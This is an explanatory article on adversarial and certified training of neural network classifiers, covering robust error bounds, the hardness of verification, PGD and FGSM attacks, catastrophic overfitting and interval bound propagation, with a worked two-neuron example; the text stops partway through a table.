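# Certified training and adversarial training: upper and lower bounds on a classifier's robust error

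## Robust error and why it has to be bounded

Adversarial training and certified training are two ways of training a neural network so that small changes to an input do not change the class the network assigns to it. Ordinary training does not achieve this. For most image classifiers, even those that are accurate on ordinary photographs, someone who knows the network's weights can take a correctly classified photograph and make the network misclassify it by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Researchers first produced such examples for deep networks in the early 2010s, and many of the defences they then proposed worked only against the attacks known at the time. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) names two that later attacks defeated: defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened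 outputs of another, and training against the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. A defence that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against a new one, so a number that covers all attacks of a given kind would be useful.

### Margin, robust error and worst-case loss

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$ and computes a score, or logit, for each of $k$ classes. Its answer is the class with the highest score. If $y$ is the true class, the margin over another class $j$ is

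$$m_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x),$$

and the network misclassifies $x$ when at least one margin is negative.

The attacker may replace $x$ with any point in a perturbation set. Unless stated otherwise, that set is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, written $C_\varepsilon(x)$, in which each coordinate may change by at most $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. In an image, each pixel may get slightly lighter or darker. The ball is only a proxy for the set of imperceptible changes, which is hard to define formally.

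Robust error is the share of inputs whose perturbation set contains at least one point that the network misclassifies. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. The unperturbed ("clean") point belongs to its own perturbation set, so an input that the network misclassifies without any perturbation also counts towards robust error. Whether an attack within $C_\varepsilon(x)$ can succeed on a single input $x$ depends on the smallest value each margin takes over that set. If all of these minima are positive, no such attack can succeed.

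Gradient descent cannot minimise an error rate directly. A count of mistakes has derivative zero wherever it has a derivative at all, as Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, points out, so training uses a smooth loss in its place. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. In terms of margins it is

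$$L(x,y) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-m_j(x)}\Big).$$

The worst-case loss of an input is the largest value of $L$ over its perturbation set. Training for robustness would then, ideally, mean solving a min-max problem over the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in C_\varepsilon(x)} L_\theta(x', y) \Big].$$

The outer minimum is over the designer's choice of weights. The inner maximum is over the attacker's choice of perturbation, and all the difficulty lies there.

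### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two classes, so that there is a single margin, and two inputs:

$$m(x) = c - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

A ReLU, the most common kind of neuron in this literature, outputs $\max(0, z)$ when its input is $z$. The constant $c$ is a bias that training could adjust. Let the clean point be $(-0.2, 0)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Both ReLUs receive $-0.2$ there and output zero, so the margin is $c$. The attacker can move $x_1$ anywhere between $-1.2$ and $0.8$, and $x_2$ between $-1$ and $1$.

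To find the smallest margin, find the largest value of the two ReLUs' sum. Hold $x_2$ fixed and vary $x_1$. The sum is then a convex function of $x_1$, and a convex function on an interval is largest at an endpoint, so pushing $x_1$ to one of its two limits never lowers the best value available. The same goes for $x_2$. Some corner of the square must therefore attain the maximum, and there are four to check:

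| Corner | Input to first ReLU | Input to second ReLU | Sum of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 1) | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| (0.8, −1) | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| (−1.2, 1) | −0.2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| (−1.2, −1) | −2.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum never exceeds 1.8, and the true worst margin is $c - 1.8$. With $c = 2.5$, the worst margin is 0.7, so the network is robust at this input. With $c = 1.5$, it is $-0.3$, so the network is vulnerable, although it classifies the clean point correctly and gives the true class a probability of 82%. Here we can tell a robust network from a vulnerable one by checking the corners, but not from the clean point alone.

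### Why exact computation is out of reach

With $n$ inputs, the ball has $2^n$ corners, which is about $10^{236}$ for a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit. Checking only the corners is enough here because both ReLUs enter the margin with the same sign. In any trained network, some neurons raise the margin and others lower it, so the worst point can lie in the interior of the ball.

There is strong reason to think that no algorithm can avoid the enumeration on every network. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a short argument using a network much like the one above. Given any graph, the network has one input between 0 and 1 for each vertex. For each edge between vertices $i$ and $j$, it adds the two neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)$, which together equal $|x_i - x_j|$. By the convexity argument,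 some corner of the input box attains the maximum. Each corner labels every vertex 0 or 1, and the network's output there is the number of edges whose ends have different labels. Maximising this one-hidden-layer network over the box therefore solves MaxCut, the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. MaxCut is NP-hard. No one knows an algorithm for it whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

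Most papers cite an older result from *Reluplex* by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017). They claimed that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input and output satisfying given linear constraints is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. For a clause of three true-or-false terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$, each coded as 0 or 1, the expression $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these outputs over all clauses can equal the number of clauses exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a fast verifier could also solve such formulas quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof, including one in the step meant to force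 real-valued inputs to behave like 0s and 1s. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. Robustness is the claim that no such input exists, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) states that deciding this is coNP-complete. The exact answer is equally hard to compute in either case.

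Accepting an approximate answer with guaranteed accuracy does not obviously help either. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Their theorem lets the input range over the whole space, not just a small ball, so it bears on robustness only indirectly. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) addresses robustness more directly. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bound within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ of the smallest perturbation that fools a network of $n$ neurons, when perturbations are measured in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the input.

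These hardness results concern worst-case networks. Soltanalian shows that the problem stays hard when small random noise is added to every weight, so the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights, but leaves open how hard typical trained networks are. The evidence on those comes from running verifiers, algorithms that try to prove an input robust. A verifier is sound if it never declares a vulnerable input robust, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. A ReLU that is certain to stay on, or to stay off, over the whole perturbation set behaves like a linear function and adds little computation for a complete verifier. Most of the computation comes from unstable ReLUs, those whose input could be positive or negative given the verifier's bounds (both neurons in the small network above are unstable). Splitting each neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case gives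 up to $2^n$ linear problems for $n$ ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues built their solver, Reluplex, to avoid most of that splitting, and tested it on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at radius 0.1. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but running one during training would still take too long. Even at one second per input, a single pass over 50,000 training images would take almost 14 hours. Training needs many passes, and earlier results no longer apply once the weights are updated.

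### Bounds from both sides

Only bounds on robust error can be computed quickly, and there are two ways to get them. An attack searches the perturbation set for a point that the network misclassifies. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps up the loss gradient and projects the result back into the set. If PGD finds a misclassified point, the input is vulnerable, but a failed search doesn't prove that the input is robust. A relaxation replaces the network's possible outputs with a simpler, larger set that is sure to contain them, and uses that set to compute a lower bound on each margin. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, is the relaxation that takes the least computation. If the lower bounds are all positive, the input is robust. If one is negative, the input may be vulnerable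 or the bound may be loose.

Over a set of test inputs this gives a chain of error rates:

$$\text{clean error} \le \text{error under attack} \le \text{robust error} \le \text{certified error}.$$

Error under attack counts the inputs that the network gets wrong either at the clean point or at the point the attack found. Certified error counts every input that the verifier did not prove robust, including those for which no adversarial example exists. For accuracies the order reverses:

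$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{empirical robust accuracy} \le \text{clean accuracy}.$$

Empirical robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a named attack, is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share proven to be classified correctly under every allowed perturbation, is a lower bound.

Training needs a chain for losses as well, which De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out. Write $x_{\text{adv}}$ for the point an attack found and $\underline{m}_j$ for the proven lower bound on margin $j$. Then

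$$\underbrace{L(x_{\text{adv}}, y)}_{\text{adversarial loss}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_{x' \in C_\varepsilon(x)} L(x', y)}_{\text{worst-case loss}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big)}_{\text{certified loss}}.$$

The left inequality holds because the maximum is taken over a set that includes $x_{\text{adv}}$. The right one holds because cross-entropy rises whenever a margin falls, so replacing the margins with lower bounds cannot lower the loss. The shortfall is the worst-case loss minus the adversarial loss, and the slack is the certified loss minus the worst-case loss. With three or more classes, there can be some slack even if every $\underline{m}_j$ is exact, because different margins may reach their minima at different points.

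### From loss to error

The two chains measure different things, and a short argument joins them. When a network misclassifies a point, some wrong class scores higher than the true one, so the true class gets a probability below one half and the cross-entropy is above $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. A mistake thus contributes 1 to the error count and more than 1 to the total of $L / \ln 2$, while a correct answer contributes 0 to the count and something positive to the total. Averaged over any set of points,

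$$\text{error} \le \frac{\text{average cross-entropy}}{\ln 2}.$$

Cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2$ at any misclassified point, including the worst point of a perturbation set, so robust error is at most the average worst-case loss divided by $\ln 2$. The certified loss is never smaller than the worst-case loss, so its average divided by $\ln 2$ also bounds robust error. For example, an average certified loss of 0.2 guarantees a robust error of no more than 29% on the same inputs. The bound is crude, because one input with a loss of 6.9 raises it about as much as ten errors would raise the robust error itself. Still, reducing the certified loss far enough must also reduce robust error.

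Frank gives a general version for two classes. If zero robust error is attainable, the excess robust error is at most the excess worst-case loss divided by the loss at margin zero, which is $\ln 2$ for cross-entropy. If it is not attainable, minimising the worst-case loss need not minimise robust error. The known counterexample spreads both classes evenly over the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$. A classifier whose score is very slightly positive everywhere except at the centre, where it is very slightly negative, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible worst-case cross-entropy. But an attacker can flip its prediction on almost every input, while a classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong only half the time. Frank regards such data as fairly atypical.

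For the adversarial loss the same division by $\ln 2$ yields much less, namely a bound on the error at the attacked points themselves. It is not an upper bound on robust error, and it is not a lower bound either. The small network shows both failures:

| | c = 2.5 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the clean point | 0.079 | 0.201 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.403 | 0.854 |
| Clean loss / ln 2 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
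| Worst-case loss / ln 2 | 0.58 | 1.23 |
| Robust error on this input | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an attack on the network with $c = 1.5$ fails and returns the clean point. The adversarial loss is 0.201, and the shortfall is 0.653. Dividing the adversarial loss by $\ln 2$ gives 0.29 for an input whose robust error is 1. For a perfect attack on the network with $c = 2.5$, the same calculation gives 0.58 for an input whose robust error is 0.

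## Adversarial training: minimising the loss at attacked points

Adversarial training minimises the adversarial loss, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. For each training image, the algorithm searches the perturbation set for a point where the current network's loss is high, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point. It runs a new search each time it returns to an image, because the weights have changed.

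### One training step

The search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which backpropagation computes in the same way as the gradient with respect to the weights. Call it $g$. Close to $x$, the loss at $x + \delta$ is roughly $L(x,y) + g \cdot \delta$. The attacker can choose each coordinate of $\delta$ separately, so the best choice under this approximation is to move every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

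$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

For a linear classifier with two classes and weight vector $w$, the method is exact. The worst margin is the clean margin minus $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write the worst-case loss in closed form on that basis. In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place within the ball, and one long step can land somewhere useless. PGD takes shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

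$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the projection $\Pi$ just clips each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its clean value. A training step with $N$ attack steps then runs as follows:

1. Draw a starting point $x^0$ uniformly from the ball.
2. Compute the input gradient and move every coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
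3. Clip the result back into the ball.
4. Repeat 2 and 3 until $N$ steps are done.
5. Hold $x^N$ fixed, compute the gradient of $L_\theta(x^N, y)$ with respect to the weights, and update them.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this the standard method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). On MNIST (handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1), they used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), they used 7 steps of size 2/255 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

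Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training against $N$-step PGD therefore takes about $N+1$ times as long per epoch (one pass over the data) as ordinary training, and training against FGSM takes about twice as long. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports timings close to these ratios. On one graphics card, an epoch took 105 seconds with 7-step PGD, 25 seconds with FGSM and 13 seconds with "free" adversarial training. Free training computes the gradients for the attack and the weight update in a single backward pass, so an epoch takes about as long as in ordinary training.

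### The attack on the small network

In the two-ReLU network the loss rises as the margin falls, so PGD climbs the sum of the two ReLU outputs. Which way it moves depends on which ReLUs are on at the starting point. With small steps and uniform random starts, there are three outcomes:

| At the start | Share of starts | Direction of the step | Final sum | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ReLUs off | 35% | none | 0 | c |
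| Both on | 16% | $x_1$ up | 1.6 | c − 1.6 |
| Exactly one on | 49% | $x_1$ up, $x_2$ outwards | 1.8 | c − 1.8 |

Each share is the area of a region divided by the square's total area of 4. Both ReLUs are off in the first region, which has area 1.4 and contains the clean point. The gradient there is zero, so an attack started there never moves and returns a margin of $c$ after any number of steps. Both ReLUs are on in the second region, which has area 0.64. Raising $x_2$ there adds as much to one ReLU as it takes from the other, so the gradient in $x_2$ is zero. The attack moves straight to the edge at $x_1 = 0.8$ and stops where the outputs sum to 1.6, although the sum is higher on that edge where $x_2$ is above 0.8 or below −0.8. Exactly one ReLU is on in the third region, which has area 1.96. An attack started there changes both coordinates until it reaches a corner, where the sum has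 its true maximum of 1.8.

With $c = 1.7$ the true worst margin is −0.1, so the network is vulnerable. PGD returns 0.1 from a start on the plateau's side, which makes the network look narrowly robust, and 1.7 from a start in the flat region. Restarting fixes this with little extra computation, since ten independent starts all miss with probability $0.51^{10}$, or about 0.001. A single step of length $\varepsilon$ does worse than PGD, reaching 1.8 from only 33% of random starts.

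Restarts work here because about half the square leads to the right answer. In an image with thousands of coordinates, the corresponding region could be too small to hit. Mądry and colleagues looked for signs of this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images. The attack ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients will not find much better points than PGD, though they allowed that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. Their experiment is good evidence about the points gradient ascent tends to reach, but little evidence about the rest of the ball.

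Maximising the cross-entropy loss can also miss a mistake even when the search is perfect, a problem that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) addresses. Suppose an attack on a three-class network can choose between two points. At the first, the correct class leads each of the others by a margin of 0.05, so the network is right and the loss is 1.07. At the second, the margins are −0.1 and 3, so the network is wrong, but the loss is only 0.77. Maximising the loss selects the first point, while attacking each margin separately would find the second.

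### Why the weight update can treat the attacked point as fixed

The last part of the training step holds the attacked point fixed while differentiating with respect to the weights. Yet the worst point depends on the weights, and it is not obvious that we may ignore this. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, says when we may. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss of one input. If the loss has a continuous gradient in the weights and a single point $x^*$ attains the maximum, then

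$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L_\theta(x^*, y).$$

At a maximum, no small allowed change to the attacked input raises the loss to first order, so only the direct effect of the weights contributes to the gradient of the worst-case loss. Training at exact, unique maximisers would therefore follow that gradient.

ReLU networks don't quite meet the smoothness condition. Mądry and colleagues set this aside because the kinks have measure zero, so training should almost never land on one. Ties between maximisers matter more, because $\phi$ then changes in a direction $h$ at a rate equal to the largest value of $h \cdot \nabla_\theta L_\theta(x^*, y)$ over all the maximisers $x^*$. An update therefore lowers the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at every maximiser.

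The small network has such a tie, between the corners $(0.8, 1)$ and $(0.8, -1)$. Suppose the ReLUs have output weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, both equal to 1, and only these weights are trained. Only the first ReLU is on at the first corner, so a gradient step there reduces $w_1$ and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The worst margin, $c - 1.8\max(w_1, w_2)$, stays the same because $w_2$ is still 1. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that any nonzero gradient at a maximiser gives a descent direction. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in which a step in that direction increases the worst-case loss at any learning rate. The same would happen here if the two weights shared a parameter, so that lowering one raised the other.

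In principle, the remedy is a step that reduces the loss at all the tied points, such as one based on the average of the two gradients in the small network. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It gained robustness faster than PGD training early on, but PGD training did better for ReLU networks with batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales activations), and they report that current theory can't explain why. Random starts may be part of the reason, because in the small network they lead to each corner equally often, so successive updates reduce both weights anyway.

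An attack that stops short of the maximum causes a different problem. At the clean point of the small network, both ReLUs output zero, so the gradient with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ is zero and training there cannot improve them, however vulnerable the network is. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a similar case, in which the wrong inner solution gives a zero direction and training stalls. Mądry and colleagues point out that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update does reduce the worst-case loss over that region, but this guarantees nothing about the rest of the perturbation set.

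*Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for approximate maximisers of continuously differentiable functions. To apply such a result to training, one would want to know how far the attack fell short of the maximum loss, which the attack does not estimate. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD training and justifies the method by its results.

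Even a step in the right direction is guaranteed to reduce the loss only if it is small enough. Feng and Paudice studied linear classifiers, for which the worst-case attack can be computed exactly, trained by gradient descent with a constant step size. For any attack radius and any number of training steps, they found a dataset on which the worst-case loss stays at least a fixed amount above its minimum for that many steps and increases infinitely often.

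### Gradient masking

A network can resist gradient attacks because its gradients are useless rather than because it is robust, which is called gradient masking. The flat region of the small network is one example, and rescaling gives another. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 changes no predictions, so robust error stays the same. But a margin of 1.7 becomes 1,700, and in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, $e^{-m}$ rounds to zero once the margin $m$ passes about 104. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD does not move.

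Training can produce this unintentionally, because the adversarial loss falls both when the network gets more robust and when the attack gets worse. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) documents it in text classifiers, where the attacker swaps words or characters instead of shifting pixels. On a set of film reviews, a classifier trained with Latorre and colleagues' method kept 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler, a word-substitution attack. To correct the classifier's overconfidence, the researchers divided its logits by a constant fitted on clean validation data. They ran the attack on this rescaled network and tested the original on the resulting texts. Accuracy fell to 18.4%. A classifier trained without adversarial examples scored 18.8% under the same procedure, so the apparent gain came entirely from the attack failing.

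### Catastrophic overfitting

Training defeats one-step attacks especially easily in this way. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The network correctly classified 90.3% of clean test images, 95.1% of FGSM examples and 0.0% of PGD examples. It did better on FGSM examples than on clean images because FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label, and the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

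Wong and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM examples first becomes reasonably robust to PGD, but then its accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. Its accuracy under FGSM stays high throughout. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

FGSM tests only the end of one long step, so it can miss errors at points along the way. Suppose that along the step the margin is 1 at the clean image, −1 halfway and 2 at the edge of the ball. The loss at the FGSM point is 0.13, lower than the clean loss of 0.31, while the worst-case loss is at least 1.31. Training at the FGSM point does not directly correct the error halfway. PGD attacks on collapsed networks support this explanation. Wong and colleagues found that the perturbations tended to fall between the centre and the boundary of the ball, whereas on robust networks they gathered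 near the boundary.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. Adding a penalty on these images prevented the collapse in its experiments, with negligible extra computation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network responds to it and ignores the rest of the image. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation plays the role of the planted pattern. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that does not show up in the training loss.

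### Keeping one-step training from collapsing

The remedy that adds the least computation is a random start. In Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, FGSM training from the clean image ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD, and starting from a uniformly random point raised this to 44.01%. Lengthening the step to $1.25\varepsilon$ gave 46.06%, but at $2\varepsilon$ accuracy fell to 0.00% again. They also checked robustness with a complete verifier on MNIST networks small enough for it to handle. Training with one-step and with 40-step attacks gave almost the same proven accuracy at radius 0.1 (96.8% and 96.7%).

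Their explanation was that a random start makes the perturbations more varied. FGSM from the clean image moves every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ or not at all, so the network is never trained on the values in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this explanation by training on PGD examples pushed out to the corners of the ball, which removes the variety. The network still reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD training. The paper's own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With a step of $\varepsilon$, half of the pixels end at the limit and the rest spread evenly between 0 and $\varepsilon$, which gives a root-mean-square change of about $0.82\varepsilon$. With a step of $2\varepsilon$, every pixel ends at the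 limit, so the perturbation is no longer shorter. Both explanations predict the failure at $2\varepsilon$, but only the second fits the corner experiment.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the method's success depends mainly on the network's ability to recover from overfitting. In its experiments, training used no random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever overfitting appeared. The network lost and regained its robustness several times and was still robust at the end.

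Whichever account is right, random starts have limits. At $\varepsilon = 16/255$, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD for one-step training with random starts, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 a random start only delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. Wong and colleagues' FGSM runs in the comparison above lasted 30 epochs. For settings that fail, they proposed running a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops.

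N-FGSM uses more noise than FGSM with a random start. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as usually drawing the start from a ball of radius $2\varepsilon$, taking a step of $\varepsilon$, and skipping the projection. It takes no more computation than FGSM with a random start and remains effective at larger radii. But its training points can lie up to $3\varepsilon$ from the clean image, so the loss there is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the worst-case loss over the original ball.

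Stronger perturbations call for a penalty on curvature. If the gradient is nearly the same everywhere in the ball, a single step is nearly as good as many. The best-known penalty, GradAlign, measures this at a random point $x + \eta$ of the ball:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big).$$

This quantity is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Minimising it requires differentiating through a gradient, which uses up some of the time that one-step training saves.

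More recent work also adapts the attack. *SORA* (2026) proposes an attack that uses second-order information, and reviews methods that adjust the step size during training. One of these methods, from 2025, sets the step size for each image according to how well the starting noise lines up with the gradient. De Palma and colleagues show that adding a certified loss can also prevent the collapse.

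## Certified training: minimising a computed upper bound

Certified training replaces the attack used in adversarial training with a calculation. For each training image, the algorithm computes the certified loss from proven lower bounds on the margins, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because this loss does not depend on an attack, training cannot lower it by making an attack fail.

Even long attacks can miss misclassified points. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small digit classifier and an image of an eight. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no misclassified point within radius 0.1, but an exhaustive search found one, which the network classified as a two.

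### Interval bound propagation, layer by layer

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the methods with the best results still compute their bounds with IBP, although it is a fairly loose relaxation. IBP gives each neuron an interval, which we can describe by its two ends or by its centre $\mu$ and radius $r$ (half its width). At the input, the centre is the clean image and the radius is $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate.

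Fully connected and convolutional layers both compute $Wz + b$ from their input $z$. Their effect on an interval is

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. If input $j$ can be up to $r_j$ away from its centre, its contribution to output $i$ can be up to $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$ away, and in the worst case all the contributions deviate in the same direction. Working with centres and radii takes two matrix multiplications per layer, while working with the ends would take four.

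For a ReLU, the interval's endpoints are more convenient than its centre and radius. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so an input in $[l, u]$ gives an output in $[\mathrm{ReLU}(l), \mathrm{ReLU}(u)]$. The same rule works for any other increasing activation function, such as the sigmoid. The algorithm then converts back to centre and radius for the next layer.

It would be possible to continue in this way to the logits and subtract the highest possible wrong logit from the lowest possible true one. Gowal and colleagues do something slightly better. A margin is the difference of two logits, each of which is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the margin is itself linear in that layer. With $w_y$ and $w_j$ for the two logits' weight vectors, its lower bound is

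$$\underline{m}_j = (w_y - w_j)\cdot\mu + b_y - b_j - |w_y - w_j|\cdot r.$$

Suppose a hidden neuron with output between 0 and 1.8 feeds both logits with weight 1. Its contribution cancels in the margin, so the formula gives it weight zero. If the logits were bounded separately, this neuron would needlessly lower the bound on the margin by 1.8. Gowal and colleagues found that merging the last layer this way gave a small but consistent improvement, mostly in networks with limited capacity.

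### The bound on the small network

In the two-ReLU network example, the clean point is $(-0.2, 0)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The first layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, so every entry of $|W|$ is 1 and both ReLU inputs have radius $1 + 1 = 2$.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −0.2 | 1 | [−1.2, 0.8] |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| Input to each ReLU | −0.2 | 2 | [−2.2, 1.8] |
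| Output of each ReLU | 0.9 | 0.9 | [0, 1.8] |
| Margin | c − 1.8 | 1.8 | [c − 3.6, c] |

The true worst margin is $c - 1.8$, so the IBP bound is too low by 1.8. Each ReLU's interval is exact on its own, since each output reaches 1.8 somewhere in the square. But the first ReLU reaches 1.8 only when $x_2 = 1$ and the second only when $x_2 = -1$. The intervals contain no information about which input produces which value, so the last step has to allow for both ReLUs reaching 1.8 at once.

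With $c = 2.5$ the bound is −1.1 and the certified loss is 1.387. The worst-case loss is 0.403, so the slack is 0.984. IBP certifies the network at this input only if $c$ is above 3.6, although the network is robust for any $c$ above 1.8.

### Why the certified loss is an upper bound

The proof uses two properties of cross-entropy. In terms of the logits, the loss is

$$L = -f_y + \ln \sum_k e^{f_k}.$$

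Adding the same constant to every logit raises the second term by that constant and lowers the first by the same amount, so the loss does not change. We can therefore subtract $f_y$ from every logit, which shows that the loss depends only on the margins. The loss also rises with the logit $f_j$ of every wrong class $j$, because its derivative with respect to $f_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$, which is always positive.

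Each margin is at least its proven lower bound at every point of the perturbation set, so the loss computed from these bounds is at least the worst-case loss over the set. Kaulen and colleagues credit this construction to Wong and Kolter.

The only change needed in code is to give the usual cross-entropy function a different vector, with 0 for the true class and $-\underline{m}_j$ for each other class. The argument works for any loss with the same two properties. Gowal and colleagues also tried hinge and softplus losses on the separate margins, but cross-entropy gave better certified accuracy on every dataset and network size they tested.

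### Following the gradient

Computing the bound uses only additions, multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs. These are differentiable except at isolated kinks, so backpropagation works as it does through an ordinary network, and the usual optimisers apply. Training requires neither an inner search nor Danskin's theorem.

The two ReLUs in the small network have output weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, both initially 1. While these weights are positive, the bound is $c - 1.8w_1 - 1.8w_2$. At $c = 2.5$, the certified loss has derivative 1.35 with respect to each weight and −0.75 with respect to $c$. A single gradient step with learning rate 0.2 raises $c$ to 2.65 and lowers both weights to 0.73. This raises the bound from −1.1 to 0.02, so IBP now certifies the input. The step changes both weights because the bound allows for both ReLUs at once, whereas training at one of the bad corners would have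 changed only one of them.

The same step, raising $c$ and shrinking the weights, also makes the margin depend less on the input. With only this one training point, training would continue until the network gave the same answer everywhere. Only examples of the other class prevent that. A network whose logits do not depend on the image has logit intervals of radius zero, so its bounds are exact. If it gives all $k$ classes the same score, its certified loss is $\ln k$, which is 2.30 for ten classes. This solution is useless but always available, and training can end up there if the bounds are very loose at the start.

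### Raising the radius gradually

The slack depends strongly on $\varepsilon$. In the small network with $c = 2.5$:

| ε | True worst margin | IBP bound | Worst-case loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.168 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −1.1 | 0.403 | 1.387 |

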